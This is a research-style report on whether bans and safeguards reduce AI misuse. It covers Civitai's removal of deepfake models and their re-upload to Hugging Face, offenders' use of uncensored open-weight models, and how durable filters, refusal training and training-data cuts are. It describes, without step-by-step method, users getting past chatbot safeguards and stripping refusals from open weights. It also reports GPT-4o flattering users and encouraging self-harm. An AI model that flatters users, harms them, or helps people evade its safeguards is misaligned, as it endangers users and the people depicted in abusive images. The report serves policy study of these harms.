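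These changes weren't enough for Civitai to keep its payment processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the company announced that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May. That same day it announced a ban on all models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company attributed the ban partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. The article predicted that the ban would significantly hamper people making such images, "at least temporarily". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* expected the ban to remove all of the nearly 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had studied.

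Civitai gave the original uploaders brief notice before removing their models, which left users time to save copies. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, and the announcement sped up their work. Some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

### How many models came back

The figure of 5,000 comes from 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data on Civitai's models and gave the reporter a list of the deleted ones, with a digital fingerprint of each file. The reporter looked these up in an index the archivists had built, which links deleted models to their new copies.

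The researchers' own paper, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), gives a different pre-ban count of models depicting real people. The share of these models that moved to Hugging Face depends on the count used.

| Real-person models on Civitai | Number | 5,000 re-uploads as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Models labelled as celebrities, to December 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 34,439 | 15% |
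| Add-ons that Civitai's data marked as depicting a real person, January 2025 (Wagner and Cetinic) | 33,804 | 15% |
| Models deleted after the May ban (404 Media) | At least 50,000 | About 10% |

The last row is the best comparison, because the other two counts were months out of date when the ban began. Users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024. At that rate, the count by Hawkins and colleagues would have reached about 46,000 by late May, close to the number that Civitai deleted.

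Even so, 10% is only a rough guide to how many models survived. The reporter could find only the copies listed by the archivists, who were still adding more. Other copies may have gone to smaller sites, private chat groups or people's own hard drives.

The share of models saved is also a poor measure of how much demand the copies could meet, because some models are far more popular than others. Based on figures from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most downloaded celebrity models made up only 0.3% of the models but almost 10% of all downloads. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 copies could meet a large part of the demand, but if they saved whatever they happened to have, the copies might meet only about a tenth.

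The ban also didn't affect people who already had the model they wanted. The celebrity models had been downloaded an average of about 430 times each, and Civitai can't delete a file from someone else's computer. Anyone with suitable photographs could still train a replacement. The ban was most likely to affect newcomers looking for a ready-made model of a particular woman.

The move to Hugging Face made the models harder for newcomers to find. The copies there had generic names, so searching for a celebrity's name didn't find them, and newcomers had to know about the archivists' separate index. Being harder to find may have reduced the models' use, as it seems to have done for Reddit's banned forums. The generic names also made the models harder for Hugging Face's moderators to recognise.

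Wagner and Cetinic conclude that such models can "migrate rather than disappear". That describes the 5,000 well, but the other 45,000 or so may have become much harder to get. A re-uploaded add-on is the same file, so each image made with it does about as much harm as before (the relative harm, r, is close to 1). The ban's net effect therefore depends mainly on how many people stopped making images, which can't be determined by counting files.

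Hugging Face was slow to act on what journalists found. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. In 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some of the tools identified the year before but still hosted many others. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without consent, but the company enforced its rules less than the site the archivists had left.

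They might have had fewer places to go if more sites had acted together. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors. Because several sharing sites depend on payment companies, those companies can put pressure on many sites at once. Britain's later blocks on pirate sites also covered many sites at once.

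### A wider count of prohibited models

A much larger study (*Monet*; Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models that their makers advertised for prohibited uses. The researchers used AI to classify the results and checked samples by hand. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models, counting different versions and copies separately. The study doesn't measure how well banned models survive, though it is easy to misread that way.

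About three-quarters of these were for sexual content and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with some overlap. Only 935 were for depicting real people, so the study reveals little about the May ban. The researchers searched for words that suggested prohibited uses, so they would probably have missed a model whose page gave only a woman's name.

Many of the 23,947 models may not have broken any rule on the site that hosted them. Wang and colleagues included a model if any of seven sites prohibited or restricted its advertised use. The largest category, sexualised poses and similar content, contained 17,499 models, but only three of the seven sites restricted such content.

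The study reports that sites themselves had copied 40.76% of the models (9,760 listings) from elsewhere. Of these copies, 8,318 were on a single archive site, where every listing is a copy because the site exists to collect listings from other sites and link to the files. On the other seven sites combined, only about 9% of the listings were copies. Some sites import models to offer a larger collection, so much of this copying would happen without any bans. It still weakens a ban, because a copy may already exist elsewhere when the original site deletes a model.

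According to the paper's summary, archiving also kept 11.99% of the models accessible after bans on their original sites. But that percentage refers to 997 of the 8,318 models on the archive site. Those 997 are about 4% of all the models in the study.

Wang and colleagues couldn't calculate from their data what share of banned models survived, and neither percentage measures it. A model that Civitai deleted and nobody copied would no longer be on any site for them to find. If Civitai had removed 1,000 models of the kinds studied, the 997 survivors on the archive site would mean that its bans had almost completely failed. If it had removed 20,000, about 5% would have survived there.

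Civitai's stricter content rules took effect on 23 April 2025, and the next day copies of a very large number of its models appeared on the archive site. These made up almost half of the study's models dated to that month. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, and the timing makes it likely that the new rules prompted it.

But the people who made the models don't seem to have left Civitai, which gained 451 new models of these kinds in April and 446 in May. A few archivists running software could have produced the whole one-day jump. Such work requires few people, as just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 archive files that Wang and colleagues traced on Hugging Face. A hosting site could remove many copies by acting against a small number of accounts. Making deepfake models can be just as concentrated. A single Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models that Hawkins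 and colleagues counted.

It is much less clear how much people use the surviving copies. Models on the archive site averaged about 23,000 recorded downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, but the archive's figures may include downloads from the original sites. Two companies also offered 3,930 of the models through online services that run them for the customer, so users don't need a powerful computer. Neither publishes how often customers use the models.

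### Does it help to make deepfakes harder to produce?

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that restrictions by sites or developers are pointless if some copies always survive. They think the choices of a few companies largely determine how easy deepfakes are to make, because most people who make sexual videos with open-weight models rely on a small number of those models.

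To test this, they counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches of Civitai, of an archive of Civitai's content, and of six Reddit forums. One family accounted for 62% of the adult models on Civitai and the archive, and 94% of the adult videos on Civitai. In the three adult Reddit forums, two families accounted for 86% of the search results.

These figures show that use is concentrated, but not that the leading models are especially suited to abuse. The family behind 94% of the adult videos on Civitai also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so it was very popular there overall. The searches also covered adult content in general, most of which may not depict real people. If the leading developer had made its model less useful for sexual content, some users would have switched to the next best one, and the effect on abuse would have depended on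 how much worse that model was.

Kamachee and colleagues mainly reply that people respond to small obstacles. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the pirated copies. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and they may give up more easily than a committed archivist. Early restrictions can also keep deepfake tools from becoming normal and communities from forming around them.

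This argument is plausible, but the piracy research is only an analogy. Someone who can't find a pirated film can pay for a legal copy, but a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute, so he might give up sooner or look harder. A direct test would compare how many new victims reported deepfakes before and after the Civitai ban, preferably separating images made with add-ons from those made with simpler tools.

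The misuse of Grok in early 2026 is more direct evidence that ease of use matters. Grok is a closed model, and in November 2025 it seemed less of a problem than the main open-weight models. In Kamachee and colleagues' Reddit searches, it accounted for 12.7% of the results in adult forums, a smaller share than in the other forums. In late December, people began using Grok's image editing feature on a large scale to make sexual images of others without their consent. On 8 January 2026, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok had produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

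Open-weight models capable of making such images had been available for more than three years by then. Many of the people who used Grok had probably never installed one, and might not have made any deepfakes if they couldn't have edited a photograph with a popular chatbot. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make on their own computers, so Grok's share of the total is uncertain. But the surge suggests that some people who want a deepfake will make one only if it's easy.

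After a public backlash, X limited some of the sexual deepfakes, but NBC News, in a report cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that people could still make the images by using Grok another way. xAI runs Grok, so it can apply the same restriction wherever people use the model. Civitai couldn't do this because it had no control over Hugging Face or over files that people had already downloaded.

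Simple online tools can also make a ban on add-ons much easier to get around. Hugging Face hosts apps that run in a web browser, so a user can upload a photograph without downloading a model or knowing about an archive. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools there. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven produced fake nude images without the user having to bypass a safeguard. For a teenager with no technical skill, these seven tools may matter more than all 5,000 re-uploaded models. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face that month to ask whether Hugging Face, the person who runs the app or the developer of the underlying model is responsible for preventing misuse.

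## Do criminals and propagandists switch models, and what do they gain?

The available evidence, most of it from 2025, suggests that fraudsters, hackers and state propagandists mainly use the same popular chatbots as everyone else and add other models when it suits them. They can choose from thousands of models without safeguards, and they have the time and skill for a complicated setup, whereas a teenager who wants a fake nude may give up unless a tool makes one in a single click. No one has measured the displacement rate for these groups. What they gain or lose by switching is better documented, and it depends heavily on how hard the task is.

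### The supply of safety-removed models

The security company 10a Labs published the fullest recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that hold the files of a model or dataset) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and found that 12,360 were linked to the removal of safeguards.

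| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The total of 12,360 counts repositories, not different models or users. Compression shrinks a model so that it can run on an ordinary computer, and several people may publish compressed copies of the same model in different file formats. On average, there were 2.4 compressed copies for every original, and one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800. A repository can also go without any downloads. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the total may include some repositories that don't belong and miss others that do.

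Producers built 57% of the modified models from Western companies' models, especially Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, especially Alibaba's Qwen. They published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

10a Labs separately counted 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate a safety-removed model, recommend one or use one by default. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. Growth sped up months before the surge in new models, and the speed-up coincided with improvements to a popular program that lets people download and run a model with one command. Developers, like ordinary chatbot users, seem to care more about convenience than the number of models on offer.

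It is unclear how many of these applications are for crime. 10a Labs classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications and judged only 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious services. All 14 were for roleplay or storytelling that the researchers label "not safe for work", including one that imitates Hitler. 10a Labs used a broader definition that covers hacking, fraud and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and relied on an AI classifier.

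Lin and colleagues also counted 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face. This figure isn't comparable with the 12,360, because it includes models whose developers never added safeguards. One of those was the most downloaded, with almost 20 million of the roughly 179 million total downloads. Someone building an ordinary product might also download it, so the downloads are weak evidence of criminal use.

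Researchers tested 84 of the models, which answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for open-weight models with safeguards. But a model that doesn't refuse may still give poor help.

### What a switch costs in quality

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index. The gap in their scores was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, so open-weight models haven't been catching up overall.

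The lag may be somewhat longer in cybersecurity, which covers the skills a hacker would want. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimates it at four to seven months.

Because of this gap, users who switch models lose a lot on hard tasks and almost nothing on easy ones. For years, models have been able to write convincing phishing emails and translate scammers' messages, so a fraudster loses very little by using an open-weight model. But someone looking for an unknown flaw in a well-defended program may need the full ability of the newest closed models.

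This difference affects how much a restriction achieves. Suppose a restriction moves every offender it reaches to another model and drives no harmless users away. The displacement rate is then 1, and the net reduction in harm is 1 − r, where r is the relative harm. If a fraudster's emails earn as much as before, r is 1 and the restriction achieves nothing. If a hacker succeeds only a third as often with the new model, and each success does the same damage, r is about 0.33 and harm falls by two-thirds. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if every offender switches models.

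The benefit is temporary, because open-weight models keep improving. If the lag stays the same, they will match today's best closed models at cyber tasks in four to seven months. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern in business. Closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, but a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated work. Sending thousands of fraudulent messages is also repetitive and can be automated.

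Open-weight models can already do some hard tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix reveals where to look, but the resulting attacks could still do a lot of damage.

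Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for a laptop or a gaming computer. Someone using one of these is probably much more than four months behind, but a criminal group or a government can rent or buy the hardware for a larger model. People can also split a task between a capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them, so the gap in quality may offer less protection than it seems to.

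### Refusal, ban or a better tool?

OpenAI's reports on the misuse of its models offer a rare view of how propagandists and organised criminals work. The company described more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that these users increasingly appeared to combine several models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added further cases. Only some of these cases look like a response to a refusal or a ban.

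| User or group | Sign of another model | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | A campaign apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it | Refusal, if the campaign used another model at all |
| Influence operation that OpenAI banned in 2024 | Anthropic later exposed an operation linked to the same people | Possibly the ban |
| Chinese-language phishing group | It asked ChatGPT what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model | Unclear |
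| Russian operation that posted videos about Africa | It had ChatGPT write prompts for another video model | A better tool for the task |
| Probable Russian propagandist writing about Africa | The user asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Gemini | A better tool for the task |

The clearest case involves a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently begun.

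Another model may have had little to do with this. The user had already sketched a six-part plan, and the status report covered five of the same topics. The wider programme had at least several hundred staff, who could have run the campaign without an AI model's advice. OpenAI found matching posts on several sites, but hardly anyone had seen them. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108.

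This failure had little to do with the refusal. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Other campaigns that did get help from ChatGPT also attracted little attention.

A propaganda campaign that switches to a slightly weaker model may do about as much harm as before, because its success depends more on its audience than on the quality of the writing. In another Russian operation, a user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

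Most scammers also use AI for simple jobs. OpenAI found that they mainly asked ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. An open-weight model would be good enough for these tasks, yet the scammers still used ChatGPT. They may have found it more convenient, or its safeguards may rarely have blocked them, since a request to translate a friendly message looks harmless.

A ban doesn't necessarily send people to another company either. The Russian operation in the table lost its ChatGPT accounts in 2024, and the accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 seemed to be an attempt to continue the same work. This is in-place evasion, although by then the operation was also using other companies' video models.

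OpenAI can see only what people do on its own services. It usually learned about another model because a user mentioned it in ChatGPT, and it says repeatedly that it couldn't confirm which model people had ended up using. A propagandist who left for good after a refusal would no longer appear in its records, so the reports are likely to overrepresent people who used ChatGPT alongside another model. OpenAI connected the two influence operations in the table only because Anthropic had published enough detail to identify the people involved.

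### What offenders write on forums

People on underground forums discuss models from every company, so researchers who study these forums can see more than one company's side. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years, for AI-related terms. They kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

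That number overstates how much criminals talk about AI. The search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", and one matching post brought in the whole thread. To learn what people were doing, two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads. They picked 300 at random and 300 by topic, and used a language model to find the rest by searching for discussions of AI coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were essential because the language model's selection made AI coding look far more common than it was.

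Most of the AI use that Hughes and colleagues found involved mainstream products. Sellers advertised supposedly unrestricted chatbots for criminals, but forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the chatbots might do. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. One much-reported product soon left the market, and its apparent developers admitted it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Interest in these products has declined since early 2024, and members now talk more about getting past the safeguards of mainstream models.

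AI was also little help to people without skills. Members who could already program said chatbots saved them time, much as they do for programmers in ordinary jobs. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next. They also had less need of AI because ready-made scripts for common crimes already circulate on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new vulnerability.

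AI made more difference to schemes that were already heavily automated and earned little from each victim or visitor. Members used it to fill ad-funded websites with content, run social media bots and help with romance scams. Even these uses took a lot of manual work, sometimes for only a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers complained about losing potential victims to AI companions.

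The forum posts also suggest that safeguards hinder offenders. From late 2024, members found it increasingly hard to get past the safeguards of mainstream chatbots, and the methods they shared usually stopped working within about a week. Many turned to methods for open-weight models. These methods keep working because a downloaded model doesn't change, but the models were generally much worse, ran more slowly and needed expensive hardware. Other members traded accounts on the main chatbot services or looked for help in evading bans.

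Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale misuse, even when individuals can get past them fairly easily. They acknowledge that this may seem odd in a paper so critical of the AI industry, but that critical stance makes the conclusion somewhat more credible. However, they infer it from what people wrote. Complaints show that safeguards are a nuisance to offenders, but not how many gave up or how much crime that prevented.

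If unrestricted chatbots did little for beginners, mainstream chatbots' refusals may not have prevented much harm by beginners either. It is plausible that the unrestricted chatbots were too weak and that safeguards kept beginners from getting useful help from much better models. But beginners also struggled to use the better models for ordinary programming, which no safeguard forbids. The safeguards probably did more to limit misuse that takes no skill, such as making abusive images.

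Prices could provide firmer evidence. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for images that mainstream models refuse to make. If safeguards are working, customers should have to pay more. A falling price would suggest that alternatives have become easier to use.

A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. Of the 61 conversations that discussed legal AI tools, 52% mentioned ChatGPT and 28% mentioned DeepSeek. Fifty conversations mentioned a total of 27 criminal products, but only six of these products were mentioned more than twice. Mentions don't measure use, but they fit the preference for mainstream products that Hughes and colleagues found.

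Forum members liked open-weight models because they had fewer restrictions and because nobody could monitor a model running on a member's own computer. But many thought these models were too weak for serious work. One said that a model on a gaming computer would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. Dupont and colleagues think this is why members put so much effort into getting past the safeguards of commercial models instead of switching to weaker ones.

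Lin and colleagues describe the threat in more alarming terms. They searched directories of AI tools and found 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards, including 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. But 37 of the 52 offered "not safe for work" roleplay, such as erotic chats, which the researchers count as malicious even though much of it may be legal. About 71% of the sites also let customers choose a closed model or one with safeguards, so their operators apparently saw demand for those models too.

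The same researchers gathered 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that involved models without safeguards. About two-thirds of these promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build one. So some criminals do use such models. This is consistent with the evidence that most forum members preferred mainstream products, especially since Lin and colleagues were looking for services without restrictions.

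### Better models since the forum studies

The forum evidence may already be out of date. Hughes and colleagues' data end in December 2025, and Dupont and colleagues' in July 2025. If open-weight models still lagged closed ones by four to seven months in October 2026, the best of them were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from between March and June 2026. That probably made them better than any model, with or without safeguards, that the forum members had written about. The complaint that open-weight models are too weak may no longer apply to people who can afford to run a large one.

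Beginners could benefit too, if newer models can find and fix the mistakes that used to stop them. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that handle routine criminal work, such as setting up servers or moving stolen money. They expect new criminal markets to appear once ordinary companies succeed in automating work with agents, and say a major change is possible in 2026.

Public forums also reveal little about closed groups and governments, which are more likely to have the money and staff to run a large open-weight model. In the status reports that OpenAI saw, Chinese law enforcement teams described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the experiments took place, and it learned of them only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

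## Which safeguards still work after a switch?

Safeguards built into a model's weights carry over to other products that use the model, but most safeguards outside the weights do not. Developers who want lasting protection therefore have a reason to build it into the weights. The two main ways to do this are training the model to refuse requests and leaving some knowledge out of its training data. Refusals are less durable, because people who download an open-weight model can remove them. Adding the missing knowledge is much harder, including for people with good reasons to want it.

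| Safeguard | What it stops best | Main cost | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on messages and answers | Known kinds of harmful request, judged by the purpose of the product | Wrongly blocked messages, and extra computing for each one | When the user leaves the service |
| Monitoring and account bans | Repeated or organised misuse | Staff time and users' privacy | When the user leaves, or returns under a new account |
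| Refusal training | Casual harmful requests in any product that uses the model | Refusals of harmless requests | When someone alters the weights, or the user picks another model |
| Leaving knowledge out of training | Tasks that need specialised facts | Less help for legitimate specialists | When the user supplies the facts, retrains the model at length or picks another model |

### Safeguards around the model

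A company that hosts a model can adjust the model's filters for each product and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because copies that users had already downloaded would keep working.

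Monitoring leaves records that are useful even after a harmful request has gone through. OpenAI's reports on propagandists and scammers, for example, drew on such records.

Attackers can often get past these safeguards even when they stay with the same model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers with ten attempts could get past leading models' safeguards about half the time, although the success rate had been falling slightly. The figures come from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, so newer models may do better.

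Safeguards around the model also complicate comparisons between closed and open-weight models. British and American government evaluators compared the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of closed American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The closed models' scores therefore reflect what they can do without those safeguards, and a hacker using a public version would probably get less help than its score suggests. He would then lose less by switching to an open-weight model than the gap in scores implies.

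### Refusals and DeepSeek's political restrictions

Anyone who builds on a model gets its trained refusals without having to write rules. If a small company makes a homework app with a closed model, the app's users also can't remove those refusals by altering the weights. With an open-weight model, the refusals last only until someone removes them and publishes the modified model. They may also be weak to begin with. Evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop working attacks or carry out offensive operations.

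DeepSeek restricts political topics in its own app and also publishes its models' weights, so the app and the model can be tested separately. In *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), the magazine Wired put sensitive questions to DeepSeek's R1 model through the app, through an American hosting service and on one of the magazine's own computers. In the app, R1 began a long answer about how the Chinese authorities treat journalists, but a message suggesting a chat about maths, coding or logic then replaced it.

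Wired found that users could avoid this kind of censorship by running R1 outside the app, which suggests that the censorship came from a filter around the model. Even then, R1 still gave some answers that followed the Chinese government's line, which Wired attributed to the model's training.

The restrictions in the weights can also vary by language. According to NIST, the American standards agency, a later version of R1 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Another of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, was about as censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who downloaded that model could avoid much of the censorship by asking in English.

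Further training can remove much of the restriction that remains after a switch. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics censored in China. DeepSeek's filter worked only in its app, but the restrictions trained into R1 remained until someone retrained the model. Many people outside China would welcome Perplexity's change, but people can remove refusals to help with weapons in much the same way.

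### Knowledge left out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning information related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents on the subject removed. To measure the effect safely, they used questions about related science that aren't dangerous in themselves.

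The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen" from a list written by a language model. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then examined the rest and discarded those that seemed to be about the subject rather than biology in general. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

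A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had caught, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The original multiple-choice test was an unreliable measure of the missing knowledge, because a model could get 46% right just by choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

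The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific papers about the subject. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text. Protections that developers add after the main training have usually failed within several hundred steps, and sometimes far fewer. One such method in the study also stopped working when the researchers trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the subject. Companies often retrain open-weight models on their own documents, so they could break a weaker safeguard by accident.

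O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Anyone who can retrain a model briefly could probably train it for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien's team expects good training material to be the main obstacle, since the test questions and papers they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble. That sum might deter an individual, but a government could easily afford it.

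The protection also depends on the user not supplying the missing information. When the prompt included a summary of a paper with the answer in it, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search without the model, so the model would add little. Their argument is convincing for a single, easy-to-find fact, but less so for a task that combines facts from dozens of papers. Another protection made the models worse at using supplied information, but none of the defences in the study withstood further training and supplied information together.

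Filtering training data doesn't work for every kind of harm. Researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without having learned any particular fact. If they are right, filtering can remove much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but it can't make a model polite or stop it from flattering users.

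It is also uncertain how well the results apply to leading models. The models in the study were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were much weaker than others of their size. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from less data, need stricter filters. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why some filters work and others fail.

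### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, released in October 2026. The model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises used later. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

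The company then measured the effect with its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Most of the scores are in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
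|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The data cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and they reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Someone who switched from K3 to K3.1 Pro still got a far better hacking tool. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers do so and the result is less flattering than simply announcing that it had removed the data.

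The effect was probably smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* partly because hacking overlaps so much with programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program works, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability. The company also appears to have built K3.1 Pro on the same base model as K3. If so, the cuts affected only the later training and didn't remove what the base model had already learned. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the training data from the start.

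The published results also don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Moonshot tested the model only as released, whereas O'Brien and colleagues also tested theirs after attempts to retrain it. Because the model's general programming ability is intact and there is plenty of public material on software flaws, retraining might take fairly little effort, but nobody seems to have published a test.

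Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on simulated computer networks. On three new networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, and Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so Moonshot seems to have met its aim. But once Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that could hack roughly as well as closed models could about five months earlier, without those models' filters.

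### Removing a skill afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, so developers would like a way to remove a dangerous skill after a test reveals it. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who work at the AI company Reflection, tried several methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used harmless targets, such as facts about geography and film directors and the ability to write Perl programs. No method met all three requirements for success: removing the target, leaving related skills intact and withstanding attempts to restore what was removed.

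Some models that seemed to have lost a fact could still recognise it. In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about places, and the models refused all 159 test questions. When given a list of possible answers that included the right one, the models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. The smaller model that had suggested the answers could do about as well on its own, which weakens this evidence. But other experiments showed the same pattern, so a developer that tests only direct questions could easily believe it had deleted a fact that was still there.

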